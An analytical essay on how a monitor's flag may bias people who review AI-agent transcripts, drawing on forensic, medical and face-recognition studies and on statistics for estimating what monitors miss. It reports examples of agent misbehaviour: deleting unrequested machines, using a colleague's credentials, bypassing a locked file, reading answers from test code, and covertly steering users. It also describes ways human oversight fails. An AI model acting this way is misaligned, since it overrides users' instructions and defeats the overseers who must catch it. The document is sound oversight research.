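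Charlton's thesis includes an experiment that he, Dror and others published in 2005. They showed 27 students 96 pairs of fingerprints in four sets, with half the pairs clear and half ambiguous. The first set came with no background, the second with a description of a minor crime, and the third with a description of a violent crime and upsetting photographs. The fourth was like the third, but the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed on the screen too quickly for the students to notice. The students called 47% of the ambiguous pairs a match in the first set, 49% in the second, 58% in the third and 66% in the fourth. For clear pairs, the share stayed near the correct 50% in every set.

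All the students saw the four sets in the same order, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the rise. Because the ambiguous pairs had no correct answer, the experiment measured how readily the students said "match" rather than how often they were wrong.

*A biased opinion* reports an experiment that avoids the second problem. The researchers trained 48 students with commentary from experts and gave each of them 72 pairs of prints, with the correct answer known for every pair. Each pair came with an invented DNA result that pointed to a match, pointed away from one or was unclear. Half the students had unlimited time to look, and the others had two seconds. The DNA results influenced the students more when the task was harder. Misleading results then lowered accuracy where the students were otherwise doing well, and correct results raised it where they were doing badly.

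So people rely on outside information when the evidence in front of them doesn't settle the question. This is often sensible, but it means their judgement is no longer separate evidence from that information.

### Examiners who read computer records

Digital forensic examiners search computers and phones for traces of what people did. Their work resembles reading an AI agent's transcript more than fingerprint comparison does. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that Nina Sunde and Dror ran an experiment with 53 of these examiners from eight countries. They gave different groups different background information about the case.

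Examiners given information suggesting innocence recorded the fewest observations, and those given information suggesting guilt recorded the most, according to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law. Even a weak hint of guilt raised the number significantly. Examiners given the same information also differed greatly in what they observed.

The result shows an influence on how examiners search for evidence as well as how they interpret it. A fingerprint examiner is given both prints to compare, but an examiner searching a whole computer has to decide where to look and when to stop, and may stop early if they expect to find nothing.

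Recording more observations isn't necessarily worse, though. If suspicion leads an examiner to real traces that others miss, it raises the hit rate. It does harm when the examiner collects ambiguous traces that seem significant only because of the suspicion, or records everything incriminating and overlooks an innocent explanation. A count of observations can't distinguish between these cases.

### Why nobody knows how large the effect is

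*Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, by Curley, Munro and colleagues, sets out the main objections to this research. It draws partly on a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, who found that information from outside the evidence can influence forensic judgements, but that the studies had many weaknesses. Samples were often small, and some studies used statistical tests unsuitable for so little data. None of the studies explained how the researchers had randomly assigned people to groups. Many experiments used students, and participants who know they are in an experiment may behave differently from examiners at work.

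Dror and colleagues anticipated the objection that their sample was small. They argued that even if another 45 experts had all stuck to their decisions, nearly 10% of examiners would still have proved vulnerable, which would be serious in a criminal court. That is a fair warning to courts, but it does little to help estimate how much weight an ordinary confirmation deserves, because the prints were difficult and the story the examiners were told was extreme.

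Some larger or more realistic studies found no effect. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint experts a comparison from either a forgery or a murder case, and the two groups made much the same decisions. Curley and colleagues also describe work by Kerstholt and others in which background information did not affect examiners' judgements of bullets or shoe prints.

Critics of the Hall and Player experiment, including Dror, replied that some experts may not have noticed the background, that participants could have talked to one another, and that people are more careful when they know someone is testing them. These doubts are reasonable, but they are not evidence of an effect. A more important limitation here is that Hall and Player varied only the seriousness of the crime. A murder is more upsetting than a forgery, but unlike a confession or another examiner's verdict, it gives no clue as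 to whether two prints match. A monitor's flag gives a reviewer the same kind of clue as that verdict. We can therefore learn little from their experiment about what happens when examiners know what somebody else concluded.

A well-known DNA study may overstate the effect of context. In a real gang rape case, analysts who may have known that an accomplice had accused a suspect decided that they couldn't exclude him as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian later gave the same material to 17 analysts without telling them about the accusation. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original result. But the sample was a mixture of several people's DNA, and Curley and colleagues describe a test in which 108 laboratories differed widely over mixtures of this kind. The original analysts might have been in the minority even if they had known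 nothing about the accusation.

The experiments are also far too small to detect an effect that would matter in AI monitoring. If knowing about a flag raised a reviewer's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 innocent cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, only twelve trials combined a non-matching pair with information that suggested a match.

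### When outside information makes examiners more accurate

Curley and colleagues object more fundamentally that bias is not the same as error. In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, students who heard that a crime was serious required less evidence before saying "match". They caught more true matches and also declared more false ones, but they were no worse at telling matching prints from non-matching ones.

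This distinction matters less for the value of a confirmation than it may seem. The reviewer in the earlier example confirms 90% of bad episodes and 5% of innocent ones. Under the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer with the same ability who requires less evidence might confirm 95% of bad episodes and 10% of innocent ones. In a test with equal numbers of bad and innocent episodes, both reviewers would make the same number of errors. But the second reviewer's confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, compared with 18 for the first. With the base rate and monitor from that example, the probability of misbehaviour after a flag and a confirmation falls from 14% to about 8%.

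Outside information can also make an examiner more accurate. An examiner who takes a suspect's confession into account will make fewer mistakes, because the prints probably do match if the suspect has confessed. Some forensic scientists add that examiners need to know about a case to choose the right tests. Others argue that it is rational to combine prior information with the evidence.

William Thompson argues that an examiner who becomes more accurate by considering other evidence can make the jury less accurate, which Curley and colleagues describe as the "criminalist paradox". Suppose a smudged print is only twice as probable if the suspect left it than if someone else did, and a confession is ten times as probable from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 20. But suppose the examiner reports a match because they know about the confession.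 If the jury gives this report the usual weight of a fingerprint match, about 135 in Tangen's test, and then multiplies by ten for the confession, it will reach a likelihood ratio of 1,350 instead of 20.

Forensic examiners and witnesses can influence each other. In the case of Josiah Sutton, who was wrongly convicted of rape, the victim's identification influenced the analysts' reading of the DNA, and the DNA result may have influenced the victim's testimony. The two pieces of evidence sounded more independent to the jury than they were.

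A company faces the same paradox when its reviewers use the monitor's flag. Using the flag is sensible if the company only wants to decide which agents to stop, but it means the flag and the confirmation are no longer separate findings.

### Whether examiners can tell

A survey of forensic examiners by Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror suggests that reviewers can't reliably say whether a flag influenced them, so simply asking them would be a poor check. Curley and colleagues report that the examiners were most likely to recognise bias in other fields, less likely to see it in their own field, and least likely to accept that it might affect their own judgements. They can't all be less biased than their peers, so some must be underestimating their own bias.

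Some forensic examiners have been very confident that competent examiners are not swayed by details of the case. Kassin and colleagues quote a chair of the Fingerprint Society, who wrote in 2007 that an examiner swayed by stories and gory images was either incapable of the job or so immature that he or she "should seek employment at Disneyland".

People can also overestimate how much background information influenced them. In the Hall and Player experiment, the experts felt that the background had affected their decisions, but the results showed no difference. A reviewer's sincere statement about whether they ignored the flag is therefore weak evidence of whether they did.

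### How similar transcript review is

Many of the conditions that made examiners vulnerable to bias are also present when people review AI agents. A reviewer who reads a monitor's summary before opening the transcript already has an idea of what to look for, much as Green did when he compared a blurred print with Mayfield's clear one. A reviewer who has just read that an agent concealed a deletion may treat a vague remark such as "tidying up" as part of the concealment. A reviewer with a long transcript also has to choose where to look, as Sunde and Dror's examiners did.

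The effect should depend on which question the reviewer is answering. In the virtual machine case, the agent plainly deleted machines other than the ones the user had named. This is like a clear pair of prints, and a flag seems very unlikely to change how anyone reads the machine numbers. But suppose the user had asked the agent to remove "the machines we no longer need". A flag could then easily change a reviewer's judgement of whether the request covered machine 6 and whether the agent knew it was overstepping. A confirmation that an action took place should therefore be more independent of the flag than a confirmation that the agent meant harm.

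Flag reviewers may also have different expectations from FBI verifiers, who knew that colleagues' identifications were almost always upheld. Someone who reviews raw flags, most of which are false alarms, may feel little suspicion about a new one. A second reviewer's situation is closer to Massey's. In the earlier example, by the time a case has passed the monitor and the filter and a colleague has confirmed it, the probability of misbehaviour is about 72%.

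The caution that fingerprint experts showed may not carry over to AI reviewers either. Fingerprint experts learn to regard a false match as the worst mistake they can make, whereas a reviewer at an AI company may be more afraid of clearing an agent that later causes serious damage. The Inspector General's consultants recognised a similar pressure in terrorism investigations, where an examiner who fears letting a terrorist go might declare a match in a close case. If reviewers feel the same way about dangerous agents, knowing about a flag is more likely to push them towards false confirmations than the experiments on fingerprint experts suggest.

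## Does seeing an AI's verdict change what reviewers conclude?

A colleague's conclusion can sway a fingerprint examiner, but a reviewer of AI transcripts usually starts from a machine's conclusion. People might trust a machine more than a colleague, or less if they have seen it make many mistakes. The closest forensic parallel is the kind of database search that led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield. The computer ranks candidate prints by resemblance, so the examiner knows from the start which one ranked highest.

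### Examiners and the computer's ranking

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, secretly changed this ranking to test whether it affects examiners. (AFIS is the fingerprint search system. A journal article on the experiment followed in 2012.) For each of 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, they used a search program to list 10 or 20 similar prints. They then added the true match to about half the lists, in first place, near the top, near the bottom or in last place.

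The 23 examiners all did casework for forensic laboratories. They received the lists as part of their normal work and did not know they were in an experiment. Each had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. Together they made 55,200 comparisons, whereas the 2006 experiments on fingerprint experts produced only a few dozen decisions.

The ranking had little effect on whether examiners recognised the true match. They missed it 26% of the time when it was in first place, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% in last place, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). But examiners spent longer on the true match when it came first. When they worked quickly, they were also more likely to miss it if it was lower down. The similarity scores that the computer displayed next to each candidate made no difference.

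False matches were rare (49 in the whole experiment) but concentrated at the top of the lists. In the lists of ten, the odds of a false match fell by about 35% with each step down. Dror and Wertheim's statistical model implies a false-match rate of about 0.6% for the first candidate and 0.01% for the tenth. Examiners recognised about three-quarters of the true matches in either position, so a declared match has a likelihood ratio of about 115 for the first candidate and about 6,000 for the tenth. The examiner's agreement was therefore weakest as evidence for the candidate the computer ranked first.

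This could be because examiners expected the first candidate to match, or because it looked most like the crime-scene print. The researchers moved only the true match, so the other prints near the top were presumably still the closest lookalikes. To separate the two explanations, Dror and Wertheim looked at the lists of 20 that included the true match. Examiners made four false matches in these lists, all in first or second place, with the true match further down each time. Dror and Wertheim concluded that the ranking had biased the examiners, since the true match should normally look more similar than a lookalike. That is plausible, but it is based on only four cases.

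Dror and Wertheim also treated 37 of the 49 false matches as possible clerical errors, because the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list despite knowing that a list could contain only one. That leaves 12 other false matches. Dror and Wertheim warn against reading the results as error rates for real casework, because their database of about 3,000 people would contain far fewer close lookalikes than a national one.

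The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding the ranking could prevent false matches caused by an examiner's expectations but not those caused by close resemblance. It matters less when weighing a match that an examiner has already declared. Using the average false-match rate for every candidate would give a likelihood ratio of about 800, roughly seven times too high for the first candidate.

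### Following wrong advice

Experiments on face recognition come closer to isolating the effect of a machine's opinion, because researchers can show people the same faces with and without it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged the faces to be the same or different, while others saw no label. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. Labels attributed to a computer and to a person had the same effect, although the volunteers trusted people less than computers to identify faces.

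The volunteers could tell matching faces from non-matching ones equally well with or without a label, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. As an earlier example showed, requiring less evidence can roughly halve the likelihood ratio of a confirmation. A flag could have this effect even on a reviewer who reads the transcript carefully and is still just as able to tell good behaviour from bad.

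Wrong advice misled doctors as well as the volunteers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested grade was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

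Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that exaggerated the danger, which is the same kind of error as confirming a false flag. Nobody has decades of experience reviewing AI agents, so reviewers may be more like the junior radiologists than the senior ones.

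People can also follow an AI without knowing which option it favours. In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that people chose the option their AI agent covertly favoured 86% of the time. They would presumably have picked some of those options anyway, so 86% overstates the agent's influence. A reviewer who sees a flag at least knows what the monitor concluded and can try to discount it. A reviewer who reads only an AI-written summary is more like the people in the trial, because they can't see which facts the summary leaves out.

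Advice doesn't always change what people decide, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. They could discuss this with an adviser first. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed what they did with the money. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because how much to donate depends on a person's values and has no correct answer. Reviewers have to decide what happened, and they may have good reason to think the monitor noticed something they missed.

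### Dismissing a true alarm

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a flag because so many earlier ones were false. In the baseline example, the monitor raises about 111 false alarms for every real case. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred flags about deleted temporary folders may not look closely at the next deletion.

Anthropic suspects that its employees have grown careless about approving agents' commands for a similar reason, since almost none of the commands are malicious. Claude Code usually asks users before running a command that isn't on their list of permitted ones. In its February report, Anthropic says this check "appears to be weak", even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands might well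 approve one that deletes machine 6 without checking the number.

This is only Anthropic's explanation, and approving a command differs from reviewing a flag. Unlike a flag, a request for approval doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, and it interrupts someone who is trying to finish their own work, whereas a reviewer's job is to find problems. But reviewers also see the monitor's mistakes constantly. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice more readily than a person's, especially after they have seen the machine make mistakes.

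If false alarms make reviewers dismiss real cases, the flag and the confirmation are still dependent, but in the other direction. The reviewer is less likely to call a bad episode bad when the monitor has flagged it than when they come across it themselves. The effect on the value of a confirmation depends on how the reviewer dismisses flags. The table uses the baseline example, in which 0.9% of flagged episodes are bad.

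| Reviewer | Flagged bad episodes confirmed | Flagged innocent episodes confirmed | Likelihood ratio | Probability after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 5% | 18 | 14% |
| Demands stronger evidence | 73% | 1% | 73 | 40% |
| Dismisses half the flags unread | 45% | 2.5% | 18 | 14% |
| Skims every transcript | 50% | 5% | 10 | 8% |

The second row assumes a reviewer of the same ability who has become harder to convince. This reviewer's confirmations are much stronger evidence, but the reviewer misses 27% of the bad episodes that the monitor caught, compared with 10% for the baseline reviewer. Becoming harder to convince is partly rational, because most flags are false. The reviewer in the third row misses more than half of the bad episodes, but their confirmations are as informative as the baseline reviewer's, because they are careful with the cases they do read.

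The last row is the worst of the four. A reviewer who skims will miss bad actions that look routine, like the commands Anthropic worries about, but may still confirm innocent actions that look alarming. The row's figures are invented, but they show that a sceptical reviewer can still be unreliable.

A shortage of time could push reviewers towards either clearing an agent's work or confirming a flag without checking. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume and speed of AI output force people to choose between rubber-stamping it and handing the review to more AI agents. But a rushed reviewer who reads the monitor's explanation first might rubber-stamp that instead, and confirm a false alarm. A reviewer who rubber-stamps either one adds little evidence of their own. The fingerprint examiners were likewise most affected by the computer's ranking when they worked quickly.

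### Do people and monitors agree about transcripts?

Recent studies have compared human and AI judgements of AI transcripts. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect from a model's written reasoning that an irrelevant detail influenced its answer. For example, a user asking for help choosing a flight might mention in passing criticism of one airline's labour practices. The monitor, built on GPT-5, was given the detail to look for. A person then answered the same question for 120 cases without knowing the monitor's conclusions.

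| | Monitor said yes | Monitor said no |
|---|---|---|
| Person said yes | 30 | 4 |
| Person said no | 10 | 76 |

They agreed on 106 of the 120 cases, or 88.3%. But two judges who usually say no will often agree even if their answers are unrelated. Here the person said yes in 28% of cases and the monitor in 33%, so unrelated answers would have agreed about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

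kappa = (88.3% − 57.2%) / (100% − 57.2%) = 0.73

A kappa of 0 means two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Many researchers would call 0.73 substantial. But kappa depends on the mix of cases, and the researchers chose the sample so that the monitor had flagged a third of it. Suppose instead that the monitor flagged only 1% of cases, and that the person still agreed with it on 75% of flagged cases and 95% of unflagged ones. Overall agreement would rise to about 95%, but kappa would fall to about 0.21. We therefore can't use the kappa from a test sample to predict the kappa for a company's ordinary traffic.

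The person didn't know the monitor's verdicts, so they can't have been following them. They disagreed with 10 of the monitor's 40 positive verdicts and found only four cases it had missed. Most of the disagreements were about reasoning that mentioned the detail and then dismissed it. The monitor tended to count this as influence, whereas the person thought the model had decided on the merits. In ambiguous cases like these, a reviewer who had read the monitor's explanation first might have accepted it.

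However, the person and the monitor still missed some of the same cases when the verdicts were hidden. The researchers included only cases in which the model's answer changed after they added the detail. In 76 of these, both the person and the monitor found no sign of the detail's influence. They may both have read the reasoning correctly, because a model doesn't always write down what influenced it. But a company that relied on their agreement would have cleared all 76. The sample also can't show how often a person would repeat a monitor's false alarms, because it left out cases in which the answer didn't change.

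Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied behaviour much closer to the virtual machine deletion. They had an AI continue real coding sessions in ways that might tempt an agent to exceed its instructions. Separate AI judges, which did the same job as monitors, then checked whether the agent had used a colleague's login credentials, got around the protection on a locked file, or changed files when the user had only asked questions.

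A person reviewed 30 of these episodes, ten for each kind of behaviour, without knowing the AI judge's verdict or which model was involved. Each set of ten had four clear positives, three clear negatives and three borderline cases. The reviewer couldn't decide two of the locked-file cases and agreed with the AI judge on 25 of the other 28. Kappa was 1.00 for the credentials and the locked files, but only 0.44 for the questions. The perfect scores cover only 18 cases, so the true disagreement rate for those two behaviours could still be as high as about 15%.

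All three disagreements were about agents that had edited only comments or documents while answering a question. The person didn't count this as misbehaviour, but the written rules covered any editing of files. Lim and Neo therefore sided with the AI judge and concluded that the person had misread the rules. They were probably right about what the rules said, but the person may have been right that a user wouldn't mind. If such edits don't count as misbehaviour, only about 55% of the episodes the judge marked for this behaviour were real cases.

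The way the researchers settled the disagreements also makes it harder to treat the human verdicts as independent. The person made the first judgements blind, but the researchers knew both verdicts when they settled the disagreements. If researchers re-examine only the disagreements and side with the AI, agreement can only go up, and any mistake that the person and the AI share will stay hidden. A company that reports how often its reviewers agree with its monitor should therefore use the reviewers' first answers, before any discussion.

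### Reviewers who could see the monitor's output

The third study gives a rough comparison between reviewers who could see an AI's findings and reviewers who couldn't. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that read transcripts for faults in the tests developers use to measure AI agents, such as answers that are too easy to guess or are left where the agent can find them. Five people first graded 770 transcripts without seeing the monitors' output, and the researchers used these grades to develop the monitors. The reviewers then graded another 742 transcripts to measure how well the finished monitors worked.

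In the second round, which the paper calls "post-validation", the reviewers had access to the monitors' output while they graded, so it was not an independent check. The table compares the two rounds using a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

| Fault in the test | GPT-5.4 monitor, output hidden | GPT-5.4 monitor, output available | Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor, output hidden | Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor, output available |
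|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can find the answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Answer is easy to guess | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Broken tools | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Agreement was higher in seven of the eight comparisons when the reviewers could see the monitors' output. We would normally expect the opposite, because the researchers had adjusted the monitors to match the first set of grades. So seeing the output may have influenced the reviewers. But the two rounds also used largely different tests and different ways of choosing transcripts, and either difference could have changed the agreement. Some of the estimates are also very uncertain. For example, the first-round figures for guessing come from only 45 transcripts.

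The GPT-5.4 monitor flagged 255 of the 742 transcripts for the fault under review, and the reviewers rejected 162 of those flags (64%). Many of the rejected flags resulted from monitors' errors about how a test worked. For instance, one test deliberately makes agents install missing software, but a monitor treated the missing software as a fault. Reviewers who knew how the test worked could correct this error even though they could see the monitor's argument.

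Seeing a monitor's output can also help reviewers find real problems. In one transcript, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read two labels from the resulting chart. The monitor flagged that the agent had instead opened the code that draws the chart, where the labels were already written. The reviewer gave this the highest severity score. Mohl and colleagues say some of the faults would have been difficult or impossible for people to identify without such help.

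In a case like this, the reviewer can check the monitor's claim against the file. Checking is harder when the monitor judges something the transcript leaves unclear, such as whether an instruction was too vague. Mohl and colleagues found that their reviewers often reasonably disagreed about whether such cases counted as faults.

None of these three studies randomly assigned reviewers to see or not see the monitor's verdict on the same transcripts, so they can't measure how much the verdict itself changes what reviewers conclude. The best evidence on that question still comes from studies of people examining faces, fingerprints and mammograms.

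## What does the share of confirmed flags show?

In the study by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers confirmed 93 of the 255 flags from the GPT-5.4 monitor, or 36%. A company can calculate this share for its own monitor without knowing how much the flags influenced its reviewers. The share estimates how often flags are right, if the reviewers are accurate and the flags they review are typical of all flags. But it doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

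When misbehaviour is rare, small reviewer errors distort the share badly. In the baseline example, reviewers confirm 5.8% of the flags (581 of 10,089), although only 0.9% of them are right. If the company knows the reviewers' hit rate h and false-alarm rate a on flagged episodes, it can correct for their errors:

share of flags that are right = (share confirmed − a) / (h − a)

With h at 90% and a at 5%, this gives the true 0.9%. But if the company thought the false-alarm rate was 4.5%, it would get 1.5%, and at 5.5% it would get 0.3%. Nobody has published a reviewer's error rate on real flags, let alone one measured to within half a percentage point.

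Reviewers can also make the share too low by dismissing correct flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

The reviewed flags may not be typical either, since companies usually send reviewers the most worrying ones. In the earlier example with a filter, 0.9% of the monitor's flags were right, compared with about 13% of those that passed the filter. If reviewers read only the flags that passed and made no mistakes, they would confirm about 13%. A company that quoted this figure as the monitor's accuracy would overstate it by a factor of about fourteen.

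Even an accurate share depends on how common misbehaviour is, as well as on the monitor. If misbehaviour became twice as common, the share of flags that are right would rise from 0.9% to 1.8%.

### Cases that nobody checks

Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. They usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a man's blood test result is above a threshold, so they rarely learn whether men with lower results have cancer. Verification bias arises when researchers judge the test only on the men who had a biopsy.

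Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with an imaginary programme that screens 500 people for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the cancers the scan missed were not counted.

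In 1983, the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes proposed a correction that assumes the unchecked people in each row have cancer as often as the checked ones. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which gives about 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. On these estimates, the scan caught 67 of about 117 cancers, and its hit rate falls from 91% to 57%.

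This works only if nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. Suppose doctors biopsied the 40 people with normal scans because they had felt a lump, and none of the other 360 had cancer. The scan would then have missed only five cancers, and its true hit rate would be about 93%. Similarly, a company that reads unflagged transcripts only after somebody complains will probably overestimate how much its monitor misses. If it instead chooses short, simple transcripts because they take less time to read, it will probably underestimate this amount.

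Researchers can relax the assumption if they record the other reasons for checking a case. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests, which would suit a company that uses several monitors to choose which transcripts to check.

Verification bias is common in medicine, and researchers often overlook it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. In another review, 26% of 145 studies had the bias without their authors recognising it.

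This bias can also exaggerate the strength of a positive result. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a breast cancer test in which doctors draw cells from a lump with a thin needle. Correcting for the bias lowered the test's hit rate from 97% to 86% and the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 570 to 222. The false-alarm rate rose only from about 0.2% to as much as 0.4%, but doubling that rate halves the likelihood ratio.

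### Verdicts that include the flag

A related problem, *incorporation bias*, arises when the final diagnosis is based partly on the test being evaluated. If doctors diagnose a disease partly from a scan and then use those diagnoses to judge the scan's accuracy, the scan will look more accurate than it is.

Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 flags and find that 300 are clearly right, 500 are clearly wrong and 200 are unclear. If they settle the unclear cases by trusting the monitor, the share of confirmed flags rises from 30% to 50%. The extra 20 percentage points come from counting the monitor's own judgement as confirmation of its flags.

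A company can have both verification bias, which affects which episodes receive a verdict, and incorporation bias, which affects how people reach that verdict. If its list of incidents contains only confirmed flags, its monitor will appear to have a hit rate of 100%, because no episode could get onto the list without a flag.

Mohl and colleagues largely avoided verification bias because people graded the transcripts in the test set whether or not the monitor had flagged them. But the graders could see the monitor's output, which may have influenced the grades that the researchers used to judge the monitor, so the 36% share of confirmed flags could be too high.

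### What 2,000 clean transcripts can rule out

Reviewing some unflagged transcripts is the obvious remedy for verification bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, recommends using a sample of them to estimate what the monitor misses. But when misbehaviour is rare, the sample has to be very large to give a useful estimate.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 10,000, of which 80 contain misbehaviour. Reviewers then read a random sample of 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour. We assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

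If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 2,000, that share is 0.15%, or 1,485 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the monitor missed no more than about 1,485 bad transcripts. If it missed that many, it flagged 80 of 1,565 bad transcripts, a hit rate of about 5%.

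The monitor probably isn't that bad, but the sample does little to distinguish a good monitor from a poor one:

| Bad transcripts missed | Monitor's hit rate | Chance that 2,000 unflagged transcripts contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 96% |
| 80 | 50% | 85% |
| 500 | 14% | 36% |
| 1,485 | 5% | 5% |

A clean sample is only about 2.6 times as likely with a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour as with one that catches 14%. To rule out with the same confidence that a monitor catches less than half of misbehaviour, reviewers would need to read about 36,000 unflagged transcripts without finding any. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, and at that rate this would take almost 14 years. Ruling out that it catches less than 90% would take about 280,000 transcripts.

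The Begg and Greenes correction doesn't solve this problem. It estimates from the clean sample that the monitor missed no cases and has a hit rate of 100%. If the reviewers had found a single bad transcript in that sample, it would estimate 495 missed cases and a hit rate of 14%. Cronin and Vickers show that the correction is just as unstable for medical screening. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected hit rate of 100%, and calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The estimate of the screening test's accuracy was about as imprecise as if the researchers had fully checked only 100 patients.

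If reviewers notice only half of the bad transcripts in the sample, the upper bound doubles to 2,970 missed cases. This is a real risk, because people who read one harmless transcript after another may stop paying attention. Mohl and colleagues allowed for such mistakes when they calculated how many clean transcripts would rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. The rule of three gives 60 for a perfect reader. They required about 75 for people, assuming people would catch 80% of faults, and about 120 for an AI system that would catch 50%. By the same calculation, people would need to read 37,500 clean transcripts to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

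False alarms would be even more damaging. A reviewer with the 5% false-alarm rate from the baseline example would wrongly call about 100 of 2,000 innocent transcripts bad. Scaling that up to all the unflagged transcripts would suggest 49,500 missed cases when there might be none. Before scaling up, the company would therefore need to investigate each apparent miss thoroughly, for example by checking the system logs or asking the user what they had authorised.

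Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on the kinds of transcripts where the monitor is likely to fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including such groups in the sample, but warns that a company must then weight the results to match its real mix of cases. Suppose 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts involve deleting files. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the others, and find five bad transcripts, all involving deletions. Without weighting, the company would estimate that the monitor missed 2,475 cases (5 in 2,000 of all 990,000). With weighting, it would estimate 50 (5 in 1,000 of the 10,000 deletion transcripts, and none of the others).

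The targeted sample gives a good estimate of missed deletions, but everything else remains very uncertain. By the rule of three, the other 980,000 transcripts could still contain up to 2,940 bad ones.

### Comparing the monitor with other reports

Reports from other sources can reveal more about what the monitor misses. Biologists use a similar idea, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

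Suppose a monitor catches 80 bad episodes and employees independently report 20, of which 16 are also among the monitor's 80. The monitor caught 80% of the episodes that employees reported. If it caught 80% of all the others too, there were about 100 bad episodes in total:

total ≈ (monitor's cases × employees' cases) / cases found by both = (80 × 20) / 16 = 100

The calculation assumes that an episode employees notice is no more likely than any other bad episode to attract a flag. This is conditional independence again, this time between the monitor and the employees. It fails if some misbehaviour is blatant and some is subtle. In the next example, employees notice only blatant cases, and the monitor also catches those far more often:

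| Type of misbehaviour | Bad episodes | Caught by the monitor | Reported by employees | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| Subtle | 900 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 20 | 18 |

The formula estimates 150 bad episodes (135 × 20 ÷ 18) and a hit rate of 90%. There were actually 1,000, and the monitor caught 13.5% of them. The formula can also underestimate the hit rate. If employees mostly noticed episodes in places the monitor didn't cover, few cases would appear on both lists.

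GovAI objected to OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports because of the same problem. The monitor had flagged every transcript employees reported, so the capture-recapture formula would give it a hit rate of 100%. But in the table above, a monitor that caught all 100 blatant episodes would also match every employee report while missing 855 of the 1,000 bad episodes.

The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 20 episodes and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to about 14% of the episodes that employees notice. If they had reported only five and it had flagged them all, it could miss up to about 45%.

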